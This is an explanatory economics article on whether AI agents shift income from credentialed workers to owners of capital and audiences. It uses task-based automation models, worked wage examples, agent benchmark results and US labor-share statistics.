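# Does agentic automation shift income from credentialed workers to owners of assets and audiences?

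## Wages, credentials, assets and audiences: what the claim says

Agentic automation is the use of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, to do work that people used to do for pay. Some economists, sociologists and commentators expect it to shift income from credentialed workers, who enter their jobs through a degree, license or professional qualification, to people who own assets. Some also expect it to shift income to people who can reach a large audience.

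Market research is a simple example. An analyst gathers data on consumers and competitors, analyzes it with statistical software and presents the findings in a report with tables and graphs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Market Research Analysts*, puts median pay for this work at $76,950 a year in May 2024, or $37 an hour, against $49,500 a year for all occupations, and lists a bachelor's degree as the typical entry-level education. If a report takes an analyst a 40-hour week, it costs a research firm $1,480 in wages. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that its model reads and $40 per million that it writes. If an agent produces the report instead, reading five million tokens and writing 300,000, the bill is $52. Paying a person the analyst's hourly rate for five hours to check the result brings the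 total to $237, which is $1,243 less than the analyst's report cost.

The $1,243 depends on guesses about token counts and hours of checking, but whatever the exact amount, the question is who gets it. The research firm may keep it as profit. If rival firms also have agents, the firm may have to cut its price, and the money would go to clients. Anthropic could take some of it by charging more. The person who does the checking might earn more per hour, since each hour now yields more reports. Or a trade newsletter with 50,000 readers, which could never afford an analyst, could start selling market reports to those readers.

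### What agents can do at the end of 2026

Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model AI as a technology that turns computing power into agents, some of which work on their own while others can only assist a person. This distinction matters for pay because an agent that can only assist still needs a person to work with. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, distinguish agentic systems from ordinary automation, which replaces or supports a particular task. An agentic system also helps choose, order and check the steps. For example, a spreadsheet that draws a chart is ordinary automation, while a system that also picks the competitors to look up, finds their sales figures, catches a discrepancy and redraws the chart is an agent.

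The Remote Labor Index tests how well AI agents complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. About a year earlier, the best score was a few percent. Hinchcliffe adds that the projects are a selected set and warns against reading the score as the share of jobs about to disappear.

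Results from Epoch AI, a research group, are more mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models their group's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. A few weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leading models, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

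The evaluation group METR measures how long a task an agent can finish with a given reliability, counted in hours of a human expert's time. By May 2026 agents had become too capable for the test, and METR was marking any result above 16 hours as unreliable. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives reasons not to treat an eight-hour result as a day of anybody's job. The tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, the human hours are those of a newcomer without background knowledge, and agents do worse when the work is messy. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges the newest model close to expert level on most intellectual tasks at a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is just one task among many. An agent is well suited to writing the market report, but less suited to winning the client or defending the findings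 in a meeting.

### Labor income, capital income, profit and rent

Labor income is the wages, salaries and benefits people receive for working. Capital income, such as dividends, interest and rent, is what they receive for owning assets. Profit is what a firm has left after its costs, and it belongs to the firm's owners.

In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use, and it usually arises because the resource is scarce. Suppose the owners of the research firm have $1 million invested in it and make $150,000 a year. If the same money would earn $80,000 elsewhere at similar risk, $80,000 is the ordinary return that keeps it in the firm and the other $70,000 is rent. Competitors who can copy the firm will gradually compete that rent away, but it will last if something stops them, such as a patent or a customer list they cannot get.

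Workers can earn rents too. A pharmacist who would stay in the job for $100,000 but earns $130,000, because the law limits who may dispense drugs, earns a rent of $30,000. Automation can therefore shift a rent from a worker to an owner, and it can also turn wages into ordinary profit without creating any rent.

Some writers define rent differently. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, calls AI a "rentier asset" and borrows the political economist Brett Christophers's definition of rent as income from owning or controlling scarce assets where competition is limited or absent. The Marxist critics Maher and Aquanno, whom Tholen cites, object that this definition makes rent indistinguishable from profit. They count only returns that stay above the average as rent, and find that even the leading technology firms do not meet that test. Tholen replies that the argument is about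 how owners get their income, by restricting access to an asset and charging for it, and does not depend on unusually high returns. That is a fair answer about the mechanism, but the narrower definition is more useful for interpreting the $1,243, where the question is how large the return is.

### Income by source and income by person

Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recalls that the economist David Ricardo dismissed fears about machinery in 1819 but had changed his mind by 1821. In modern terms, Ricardo had come to see the Industrial Revolution as capital-biased technological change, which lowers the demand for labor and raises the demand for capital. If the bias is strong enough, wages fall while total output grows.

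This is a point about the split between wages and profits, which economists call the factor distribution of income, as Krugman notes. The split among people can change independently. Suppose a firm pays two people $80,000 each. If agents lead it to pay one of them $120,000 and the other $40,000, labor's share of the firm's income stays the same, but one now earns three times as much as the other. If the firm instead cuts both to $60,000 and pays out the $40,000 it saves as dividends, labor's share drops by a quarter, but if they own the firm in equal parts, each still takes home $80,000. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* also distinguishes the danger that some workers will earn far more than others from the danger that machines will outdo people at everything, so that all income goes to the owners of capital.

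Ownership in the United States looks nothing like the firm with two equal owners. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech by a governor of the Federal Reserve, gives the top tenth of households 59% of wealth and the bottom half less than 3%. If new capital income followed existing wealth, then out of every $100 about $59 would go to that top tenth and under $3 to the bottom half. (This is rough, since wealth includes houses as well as shares.)

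Most of the workers who would lose income under this claim are not poor. The median market research analyst, for example, earns over 50% more than the median worker. Moving income from such workers to shareholders is largely a transfer within the upper half of the income distribution, and some of the workers are shareholders themselves. This shift could widen the gap at the very top while barely changing the gap between the middle and the bottom.

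During 2026, Krugman became somewhat less pessimistic about the extreme scenarios for labor and capital, but more worried about the reward to many traditionally valuable skills. These views are compatible. The US labor share is at a record low and the college wage premium has fallen, but these are separate facts, and neither is enough to establish its cause.

### Why a credential raises pay

The most familiar explanation is skill. In Gary Becker's 1964 human capital theory, schooling is an investment that makes workers more productive, and employers pay for the extra output. An agent that supplies the same skill for $52 lowers the price of that skill, however many years it took to learn. It may also raise the value of related skills. *Who benefits from AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, notes that running a team of agents takes clear writing, workflow design,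 delegation and quality oversight, and that these abilities are already more common among people with more education and income.

A degree could also raise pay without teaching anything useful. In Michael Spence's 1973 signaling model, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, regardless of education. Employers cannot tell them apart, but they can see education. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers, who find studying easier, *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers stay away if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which requires *y\** to be above 1. The more productive workers enroll if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which requires *y\** to be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts workers correctly, and those with the degree earn more.

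AI could remove this difference in cost. If it does enough of the coursework that both kinds of worker can graduate for *y*/2, both will enroll, and employers can no longer use the degree to tell them apart. Employers may also find better ways to sort applicants. Well before today's agents, a 2020 study by Phillip Brown and Manuel Souto-Otero found that UK job advertisements put less weight on educational credentials and more on "job readiness". Tholen cites the study and links the change to online tests and other digital ways of assessing applicants.

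Licensing also raises the price of professional work, even when the skill is common, because the law limits who can offer it. An agent that drafts a flawless document does not change who may sign it. Because this part of a professional's pay depends on statutes and regulators, it can persist after the skill stops being scarce.

Many credentials combine all of these. A medical degree teaches and sorts students and, with a license, excludes everyone else from practicing. Certification is voluntary for market research analysts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so their credentials only teach and sort.

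### In what sense an audience is an asset

An audience owner is a person or firm that can reach many people repeatedly at low cost and earn money from doing so. Examples include podcasters, newsletter writers, newspapers and shops with large mailing lists. If 1,000 of the trade newsletter's 50,000 readers pay $100 a year, it takes in $100,000 a year, and each extra issue costs almost nothing to send. An audience is an asset because the money or effort spent building it brings in income later. Large technology companies depend on a similar relationship with their users. Tholen cites Kean Birch and colleagues, who argue that the big platforms' key asset is their users, more than the data about them.

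An audience is an unusual asset because its owner usually has to keep working to maintain it. A shareholder can collect dividends without working, and a building's owner can hire a manager to handle repairs. An audience shrinks quickly without new material, which usually has to come from the person who attracted it. Much of what looks like a return on an asset is therefore pay for continuing work.

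An audience is also hard to sell. Someone who buys a personal newsletter gets a list of addresses, but the readers may not like the new writer. An audience attached to a brand is easier to sell, which is one reason a media company is closer to an ordinary capital owner than a lone creator is.

Creators often reach their audiences through platforms they don't own. A creator with a million followers on a social network reaches them only as far as the network's ranking system allows, and a change in the ranking can halve the creator's income overnight even if the work is as good as before. An email list is safer, though spam filters can still block the emails. Like a landlord, the platform may collect some of the rent from an audience.

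### Four links, and people who stand on both sides

In Tholen's strong version of the claim, credentialed workers lose the scarcity that gave them bargaining power once employers can get expertise as a cheap tool they can own. Competition among AI models only makes this worse for workers. The few firms that control the chips, cloud services and proprietary systems beneath those models then collect the gains as rent. These two mechanisms are separate, because workers can lose out even if those firms fail to collect rent, in which case the savings go to customers.

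It helps, then, to split the claim into four links.

1. Agents lower pay for credentialed tasks.
2. Owners, rather than customers, keep the savings.
3. Audience owners gain as well as capital owners.
4. The shift in income concentrates power.

Many forecasts about pay are more confident than the evidence supports. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) says that agents could speed up a shift from labor to capital, but that the evidence so far is mixed. Some firm-level studies found that AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff, but in those studies a person was using AI as a tool. Nobody knows whether the effect would hold for systems that run a whole workflow. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a Census survey in which 18% of US firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI, but says that data linking this use to changes in workers'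 income are still too poor for a direct estimate.

The savings stay with owners only if something keeps rivals from cutting prices. Barr describes two extremes, one in which AI is a cheap commodity whose gains spread widely and one in which a few firms dominate the market, and declines to predict either. "Owners" is also too broad a term. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in the newsletter LongYield, says that earnings may shift to "shareholders of firms that develop or use AI". But firms that develop AI sell it to firms that use it, so each dollar that Anthropic adds to the $52 bill is a dollar less for the research firm.

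The newsletter can now publish market reports cheaply, but so can many others, and its readers have no more time to read them. It gains from its audience only if readers' attention and trust stay scarce while reports become plentiful. The last link also does not follow from the others. Professional pay could fall broadly without giving any one group more power over laws or markets, and a few firms could gain that power while wages held up.

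Classifying people as winners or losers is harder than classifying incomes, because one person can be a worker, a shareholder and an audience owner at once. Partners in a consulting firm, for example, do credentialed work and also own the business. *What happens when the elite-human-capital jobs get automated away?*, a post on the blog Precariat Musings, repeats reports in the Australian Financial Review that PwC Australia used 18 agents in place of much of a 40-person team, cut a project from 18 months to 90 days, and raised average partner pay although profits fell. The people who left the team and the partners who stayed may well have held similar degrees.

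If agents reduce the market research analyst's $76,950 salary by a tenth, an analyst with $100,000 in an index fund would need an extra 7.7 percentage points of return every year to make up the loss. With $1 million in the fund, the analyst would need less than one extra point. If the analyst also writes the trade newsletter on weekends, the agents would reduce the cost of producing each issue.

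## How automating tasks divides income between workers and owners

Whether AI agents lower pay for credentialed work depends only partly on how well they do it. Economists usually study the question with a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by either labor or capital. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo use their version, the best known, to explain how automation can make an economy more productive and still reduce demand for labor.

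The model suits AI agents because they can often do some of a job's tasks but not others, as in the market report example. Restrepo's (2023) research review, *Automation*, treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within a narrow task, such as when a welding robot replaces a person who welds car parts. This assumption is reasonable for many tasks, though not for most jobs. Restrepo mentions dealing with customers as a possible exception because some customers prefer to talk to a person.

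### A threshold between machines and people

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) study European public budgets using a model that orders all the tasks in the economy from 0 to 1, with the easiest ones for machines first. Capital can do the tasks up to some threshold *I*, and only people can do the rest. Capital here includes chips and software as well as buildings and machinery, so an AI agent counts as capital. Below the threshold, capital does a task when a unit of it costs less with capital (*r*) than with labor (*w*). The model represents progress in AI as a rise in *I*.

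Automating more tasks (a rise in *I*) affects workers in two ways. The displacement effect pushes wages down, because the people who used to do the newly automated tasks must compete for the tasks that remain. The productivity effect raises demand for labor in those remaining tasks, because production gets cheaper and the economy produces more. A machine that does a task for 95% of what a worker costs displaces as many people as one that does it for 5%, but it saves far less, so its productivity effect is smaller. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies with small savings "so-so" automation, and these are the most likely to hurt workers.

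### A worked example

In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task, and one unit of capital or labor produces one unit of any task it can do. The economy has *K* units of capital and *L* units of labor. Capital spreads evenly over a fraction *I* of the tasks and labor over the other 1 − *I*, which gives total output of

Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I)

Since every task receives equal spending, the labor share is 1 − *I*, and the wage is (1 − *I*)*Y*/*L*. If *L* is 1 and *I* rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the labor share falls from 60% to 50% however much capital there is, but the wage can rise or fall.

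| Capital | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 1.96 to 2.00 | 1.18 to 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Stays at 10 | 4.92 to 6.32 | 2.95 to 3.16 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Grows from 1 to 1.63 | 1.96 to 2.55 | 1.18 to 1.28 | Stays at 0.78 |

With only one unit of capital, a unit of work costs 0.78 when a machine does it and 1.18 when a person does. Automation therefore saves only a third, and that saving disappears as more tasks compete for the same capital. Output grows by 2%, and workers get a much smaller share of it. With ten units, capital initially costs one-fifteenth as much as labor. Output grows by 28%, enough to raise the wage by 7% even though labor's share falls by ten percentage points. Capital's income grows by 61%.

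Calculus gives the general condition. If capital and labor are fixed, the proportional change in the wage as the threshold rises is

d ln w/dI = ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − I)

The first term is the productivity effect, which is larger when capital is cheaper relative to labor. The second is the displacement effect, which comes from concentrating the same workforce in fewer tasks. At *I* = 0.4 the displacement effect is 1.67, so by itself it lowers the wage by about 1.67% when another 1% of all tasks is automated. The productivity effect is ln(1.5), or 0.41, with one unit of capital and ln(15), or 2.71, with ten. On net, the wage falls by about 1.3% with one unit of capital and rises by about 1.0% with ten.

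For the wage to rise at *I* = 0.4, capital has to do the work at least 5.3 times more cheaply than people. If the guesses about token counts are right, the agent in the market research example was about 25 times cheaper, since it replaced 35 hours of an analyst's time, worth $1,295, for $52. One firm's bill is weak evidence about a whole economy, though, because the price of running agents would rise if every firm did the same and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

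The bar also gets higher as automation proceeds. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes the same two forces in a more general model. The productivity effect grows with the amount of capital per worker, and the displacement effect grows with the share of tasks that machines already do, because displaced workers crowd into an ever smaller set of tasks. In the simple version, capital must be 7.4 times cheaper than labor at *I* = 0.5, and about 22,000 times cheaper at *I* = 0.9. (The limit in which machines can do everything needs separate treatment.)

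### Whether capital can keep up

So far the amount of capital has been fixed, but a higher return on capital attracts investment. The last row of the table shows what happens if capital grows until its return is back at 0.78. Capital increases by 63%, and the wage rises to 1.28 instead of falling to 1.00. The labor share still falls to 50%.

This is an instance of a general result that Restrepo traces to the economist Herbert Simon in 1965. With competition, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and a fully elastic supply of capital, automation raises wages on average. Automation lowers the cost of production, and competition forces firms to pass the saving on. Because the supply of capital is fully elastic, its owners earn the same return per unit as before, so the gain has to go to workers.

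Bastani and colleagues show that the effect on wages depends on the supply of capital. They assume that automating a task initially saves 20% of its cost, and that machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output then grows by 12% and wages rise if the European Union can draw in as much capital as it wants at a given world return, but wages fall if the capital stock is fixed. Even when capital can expand this way, the wage gain can be small. In the one-sector version above, starting from a 60% labor share, a 20% saving on another 5% of tasks raises the wage by about 2% and output by about 11%, with most of the extra output going to the owners of the extra capital.

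Data centers and power supplies take years to build, so for AI agents the assumption of fixed capital is closer to the truth in the short run and the assumption of elastic capital is closer in the long run. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* treats the problem as a race between automation and capital accumulation. The saving rate needed to keep wages from falling is higher when computing power grows faster and when many tasks lie just beyond what machines can currently do. If agents improve faster than firms can build the capital to run them, wages could fall for some years and recover later.

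### New tasks for labor

After two centuries of automation, people still do a large share of the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this partly to the economy continually creating tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. They call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both the labor share and demand for labor.

Suppose there are 100 tasks with equal spending on each, and capital does 40 of them. If agents take over ten more, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 50%. If 25 new tasks then appear that only people can do, labor has 75 out of 125 and its share is back at 60%. Labor needs 25 new tasks to make up for losing ten because the new tasks also reduce the share of spending that goes to its existing ones.

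Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate these forces. They attribute the slow growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Agentic automation may well create new tasks, such as designing workflows for agents and checking their output. But a new task helps labor only while people remain better or cheaper at it, and an agent that can write a report may soon be able to check one. Bastani and colleagues avoid forecasting new tasks by treating their 5% as a net figure, with any new work for people already subtracted.

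### "Resolving the automation paradox"

In the example with ten units of capital, the labor share falls and the wage rises. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that this combination is normal in rich countries today.

The argument starts with a theorem about a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, in which technology can change the labor share, λ. The wage equals λ times output per worker. With constant returns, output per worker depends only on λ and on capital per worker, *k*, so the labor share that maximizes the wage depends only on *k*. Automation that lowers the labor share will raise wages if the share is above this level and reduce them if it is below.

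In the worked example, with one unit of capital per worker, wages are highest when labor's share of income is about 78%, so an economy at 60% has already automated more than is best for its workers. With ten units per worker, wages are highest at a share of about 46%, so workers gain when automation lowers their share from 60% to 50%.

The theorem does not show whether the labor share in a real economy is above or below the level that maximizes wages. Autor and Kausik estimate this by fitting a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other industrialized countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. The share fell by about 0.1% a year, which by this estimate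 added roughly 0.24% a year to wages, or 16% of actual real wage growth over the period. In the other countries the labor share rose slightly, which by the same method held wage growth back by 6%.

A serious problem with these estimates is that they depend on the unit used to measure capital. The formula behind them contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, with capital in dollars or euros. With capital in thousands of dollars and the same fitted coefficient, the US figure would change from 2.4 to about −2, and a falling labor share would appear to lower wages even though the economy was the same. The condition in the worked example avoids this because *w*/*r* compares the costs of doing the same task in two ways, so the units cancel. Determining whether wages rise or fall requires knowing how much cheaper machines are at the tasks they take over, and capital per hour is a poor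 substitute for that. The 16% comes from the same formula, so it has the same problem.

An earlier estimate gives some independent support for the direction of the result. Restrepo reports, from joint work with Acemoglu, that automation has raised US wage levels by 6% since 1980. That is roughly 0.15% a year, somewhat below Autor and Kausik's figure but of similar size. The estimate comes from a task model that assumes competition and an elastic supply of capital, so it doesn't test those assumptions.

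Workers' gain depends heavily on competition between firms. In the example with ten units of capital, if firms use the transition to agents to raise prices 10% above their costs, the wage is 2.87 instead of 3.16, below the 2.95 workers earned before. A markup of just over 7% would cancel their gain. If the labor share falls because firms gain market power or extract rents, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too, with no offsetting rise in productivity.

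Constant returns are also doubtful for the firms that develop AI. Training a model is a large one-time expense, while each use is cheap, so a developer has to charge more than the cost of each use to recover the cost of training. The paper's main result is therefore most credible in industries where many firms can buy similar agents and compete for the same customers.

### Better agents and more agents

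Agentic automation can advance in two ways. Agents can learn tasks that only people could do before, such as interviewing customers, or firms can run more agents on tasks that agents already do, for instance because the price per token halves. Restrepo calls the first kind of change the extensive margin and the second the intensive margin.

When automation takes over tasks that workers used to do, it lowers the labor share of the firms and industries that adopt it, whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The clearest evidence comes from industrial robots. Restrepo cites a finding that when a US industry goes from no robots to ten per thousand workers, its labor share falls by five percentage points, its value added grows by 12.5%, and its employment falls by 6.25%. It is harder to tell whether the whole economy's labor share rises or falls, since wages and the mix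 of industries also change. If people spend more on health care and teaching, which still use a lot of labor, the overall share falls by less. Bastani and colleagues include such a shift toward public services, but it is very small in their main scenario.

On the intensive margin, more AI capital lowers labor's share of income only if AI and labor are gross substitutes, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them is above one. Suppose the number of agents grows by 10% while the number of workers doesn't change. With an elasticity of 2, the price of an agent falls by about 5% relative to the wage, so spending on agents rises by about 5% relative to spending on workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, the relative price falls by about 20%, so spending on agents falls relative to spending on workers.

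*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) proves this condition in a model with labor, AI capital and ordinary physical capital. More AI capital raises the wage as long as the elasticity is below a different threshold, 1/α, where α is the share of physical capital in production. With α at 0.33, this threshold is about 3. At an elasticity of 2, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, and reduces the labor share from 53% to 52.5%.

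| Elasticity between AI and labor | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Rises | Rises |
| Between 1 and about 3 | Falls | Rises |
| Above about 3 | Falls | Falls |

Wabenga Yango calls the choice of 2 conservative, since most estimates of the elasticity between labor and capital in general are between 0.4 and 0.7, and even a well-known high estimate is only about 1.3. The choice is conservative for the claim that wages rise, but it favors the claim that labor's share falls, because most of those estimates would put the economy in the first row of the table, where labor's share rises.

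None of these estimates is about AI agents. A lathe needs a machinist to run it, but an agent that can finish a report alone is a much closer substitute for an analyst. The elasticity could be above one for agents even if it is below one for most other capital, and nobody has measured it well enough to rule out the last row. Simulations cannot settle this, since they depend on the same unknown parameters. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, ran many versions of a task model and found that the labor share depends mostly on capital per worker while wages respond more to the stock of knowledge, so wages and the labor share can move independently.

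### Credentialed workers and everyone else

An average wage hides what matters most for the claim about credentials. To see the effect on relative pay, split labor into two groups. Let 40% of workers be credentialed and 60% not, and let each group start with 30% of all tasks, with capital doing the other 40%. Capital stays at ten units. With equal spending on every task, each group's total pay is proportional to the number of tasks it does, so

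credentialed wage / other wage = (credentialed tasks / other tasks) × (other workers / credentialed workers)

At the start this ratio is (30/30) × (60/40) = 1.5, so credentialed workers earn 50% more. If agents then learn only credentialed tasks, pay changes as follows.

| Situation | Credentialed wage | Other wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 3.65 | 2.43 | 60% |
| Agents take a third of credentialed tasks | 3.16 | 3.16 | 50% |
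| Agents take two-thirds, nobody changes jobs | 1.91 | 3.82 | 40% |
| Agents take two-thirds, credentialed workers can change jobs | 3.12 | 3.12 | 40% |

In the first step, credentialed workers lose 13% of their pay, other workers gain 30%, and the premium disappears. The average wage rises, as it did before. Other workers gain because the economy produces more and they still have all of their tasks. Owners of capital gain the most, at 63%.

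Automation must cut costs much more to raise the pay of a displaced group than to raise the pay of labor as a whole. Ten percent of all tasks is a third of what credentialed workers do, so the loss is concentrated on them. At the starting point, capital would have to be 28 times cheaper than a credentialed worker for that worker's pay to rise. If capital can expand at a constant return, it would have to be only 2.7 times cheaper. The market research agent is about 25 times cheaper, which falls between the two thresholds. Whether analysts as a group gain or lose could therefore depend on how quickly firms can add computing power.

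The last two rows of the table show how much changing jobs matters. If credentialed workers are stuck in their occupations, their wage falls to half that of everyone else. If they can move, they take other jobs until wages are equal. They recover most of their loss, but other workers earn 3.12 instead of 3.82. Restrepo's model uses a matrix to represent these knock-on effects. He finds that when the supply of capital is elastic, automation lowers a group's real pay only if its members cannot easily move to other work and the cost savings are small.

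In recent decades, mostly workers without degrees met both conditions. Restrepo attributes much of the rise in US wage inequality to the automation of their tasks, which brought small productivity gains and left them with few good alternatives. Earlier, spinning and weaving machines took work from skilled artisans. Automation does not inherently favor educated workers, and agents could harm them too.

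Two groups are still a crude division, because tasks within the same occupation differ in how much expertise they need. In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson found that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens the work to more people but lowers its wage, while automating its simpler tasks does the reverse (as summarized in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, 2026). If an agent takes over the statistics in market research, for example, many more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls. If it only cleans data and formats tables, the remaining work is harder on average, and those who can do it earn more. Two occupations with equal AI exposure may see opposite changes in pay.

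Hiring at firms that adopt agents is poor evidence of how automation divides income between workers and owners. A consulting firm that automates a tenth of its analysts' tasks may still need more analysts if lower prices bring in 20% more business. But much of that business comes from rivals, which then need fewer analysts. Restrepo warns that comparisons between adopting and non-adopting firms capture this shift in customers but miss the overall productivity gain and workers' ability to find other jobs.

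### What the model leaves out

The simple model assumes that everyone who wants to work has a job, so displaced workers move to other tasks at lower wages instead of becoming unemployed. The model also divides income between labor and capital but leaves out who owns the capital. In an extension by Bastani and colleagues, foreigners supply the new capital, and the income from it goes abroad.

In the basic version, wages contain no rents either, but many credentialed workers do earn rents. If the law changed to allow a machine that does the work of the pharmacist whose $130,000 salary includes a $30,000 rent, and the machine cost $110,000 a year, the employer would save $20,000 by buying it. The pharmacist would lose the $30,000 rent, leaving the two together $10,000 worse off. Rents can therefore make automation profitable for owners even when it makes the economy less productive, so the productivity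 effect may not compensate workers.

The model also leaves out market power, except in versions that add a fixed markup. Without market power, it cannot show who keeps the savings. The 10% example above suggests how much market power could change the results.

The task model does not include audiences. It treats the work in each task as interchangeable, so a market report is worth the same whoever publishes it. The trade newsletter's 50,000 readers are neither labor nor capital, so whatever they pay would count as wages for the writer or as a return on the newsletter's equipment. Including audiences would require adding an input that agents cannot produce, such as readers' attention or trust, and estimating how spending on it changes when reports become cheap.

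## What the record-low labor share shows

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in US nonfarm businesses received 52.7% of the value those businesses produced. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) lists this as the lowest labor share since the series began in 1947. Most of the decline happened before anyone used AI agents, so agents can't have caused most of it. The record could still be a sign that agents are already moving income to owners, because in the task model, agents lower the labor share when they take over people's work.

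The labor share reached 66.2% at the end of 1960 and was still 63.9% in early 2000. It had fallen to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and to 52.8% in the second. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), a post by New York Fed economists, dates the start of the decline to the early 2000s. The share dropped sharply in the 2008 financial crisis, stabilized in the 2010s, and fell again after the pandemic, to 1.6 percentage points below its earlier level. Roughly three-quarters of the 11-point fall since 2000 therefore came before the pandemic.

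### How the bureau computes the share

The basic formula is

labor share = (employees' compensation + estimated labor income of the self-employed) / value of output

Compensation includes bonuses and employers' pension contributions as well as wages. The nonfarm business sector accounts for about three-quarters of GDP. It leaves out government and the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves.

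The labor share falls when hourly pay, adjusted for prices, grows more slowly than productivity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.4% and real hourly compensation by 0.7%. If businesses' own prices rose as fast as consumer prices, that gap would lower a labor share of 53.6% to 52.7%. Real pay can therefore rise while the labor share falls.

Small movements in the labor share mean little, because the bureau revises its data. Between its first and second estimates for the third quarter, it raised annualized output growth by 1.2 percentage points. That revision alone lowers the labor share by about 0.16 points, more than the difference between 52.8% and 52.7%.

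The self-employed are a bigger problem, since nobody records how much of their income is pay for work. The bureau assumes they earn the same hourly wage as employees, as Karabarbounis (2023) explains in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, a review published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2024. Suppose a self-employed market researcher works 2,000 hours and makes $110,000 after expenses. If employees earn $37 an hour, the bureau would count $74,000 as labor income and the other $36,000 as capital income, even if the researcher owns little more than a laptop. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that the self-employed have the same labor share as other businesses. If that share were 60%, $66,000 would count as labor income.

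This choice changes the size of the decline, but the US labor share falls in all six versions that Karabarbounis computes. The declines in five of them are listed below, in percentage points.

| Version | Change, 1946–2022 | Change per decade, 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed earn employees' wages (closest to the bureau's) | −9.3 | −2.3 |
| Self-employed have the same labor share as others | −6.5 | −1.8 |
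| The same, without housing | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| The same, without government | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| Corporations only | −7.2 | −3.3 |

The measured labor share is somewhat too low because it leaves out some stock pay. When a programmer exercises ordinary stock options, the gain counts as compensation, but gains on options that the tax code treats as capital gains do not. Karabarbounis cites research estimating that between a third and half of stock options get this capital-gains treatment. If this uncounted pay has grown relative to wages, the labor share has fallen less than measured.

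Depreciation matters more as firms buy more computers, which wear out or become obsolete quickly. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages and spends $15 on replacing old equipment, which leaves $25 for its owners. If output rises to $105 but the extra $5 goes to replacing chips, the labor share falls from 60% to 57% although the owners still get $25. Subtracting depreciation from output would avoid this problem, but it would add measurement error because statisticians can only estimate depreciation.

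Barr said in a November 2026 speech that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the decline in labor's share, but that a downward trend remains after adjustments (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

### A second measure, and other countries

The Commerce Department publishes employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it is below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that the share was 51.4% a year earlier and 58% in 1980, and that corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7% of income between 1980 and 2025. Revisions may account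 for some of the fall over the past year, since the 51.4% and 49.6% figures come from different releases.

The 50% line has no special meaning, because this measure counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay for work, which Karabarbounis calls the least satisfactory way to treat that income. Self-employment income was about 7% of GDP in 2019, so counting 60% of it as labor income would add about four points and put the share back above half. But both measures have fallen. The Commerce Department's is down 8.4 points since 1980, and the bureau's is nearly ten points below its 1980s average.

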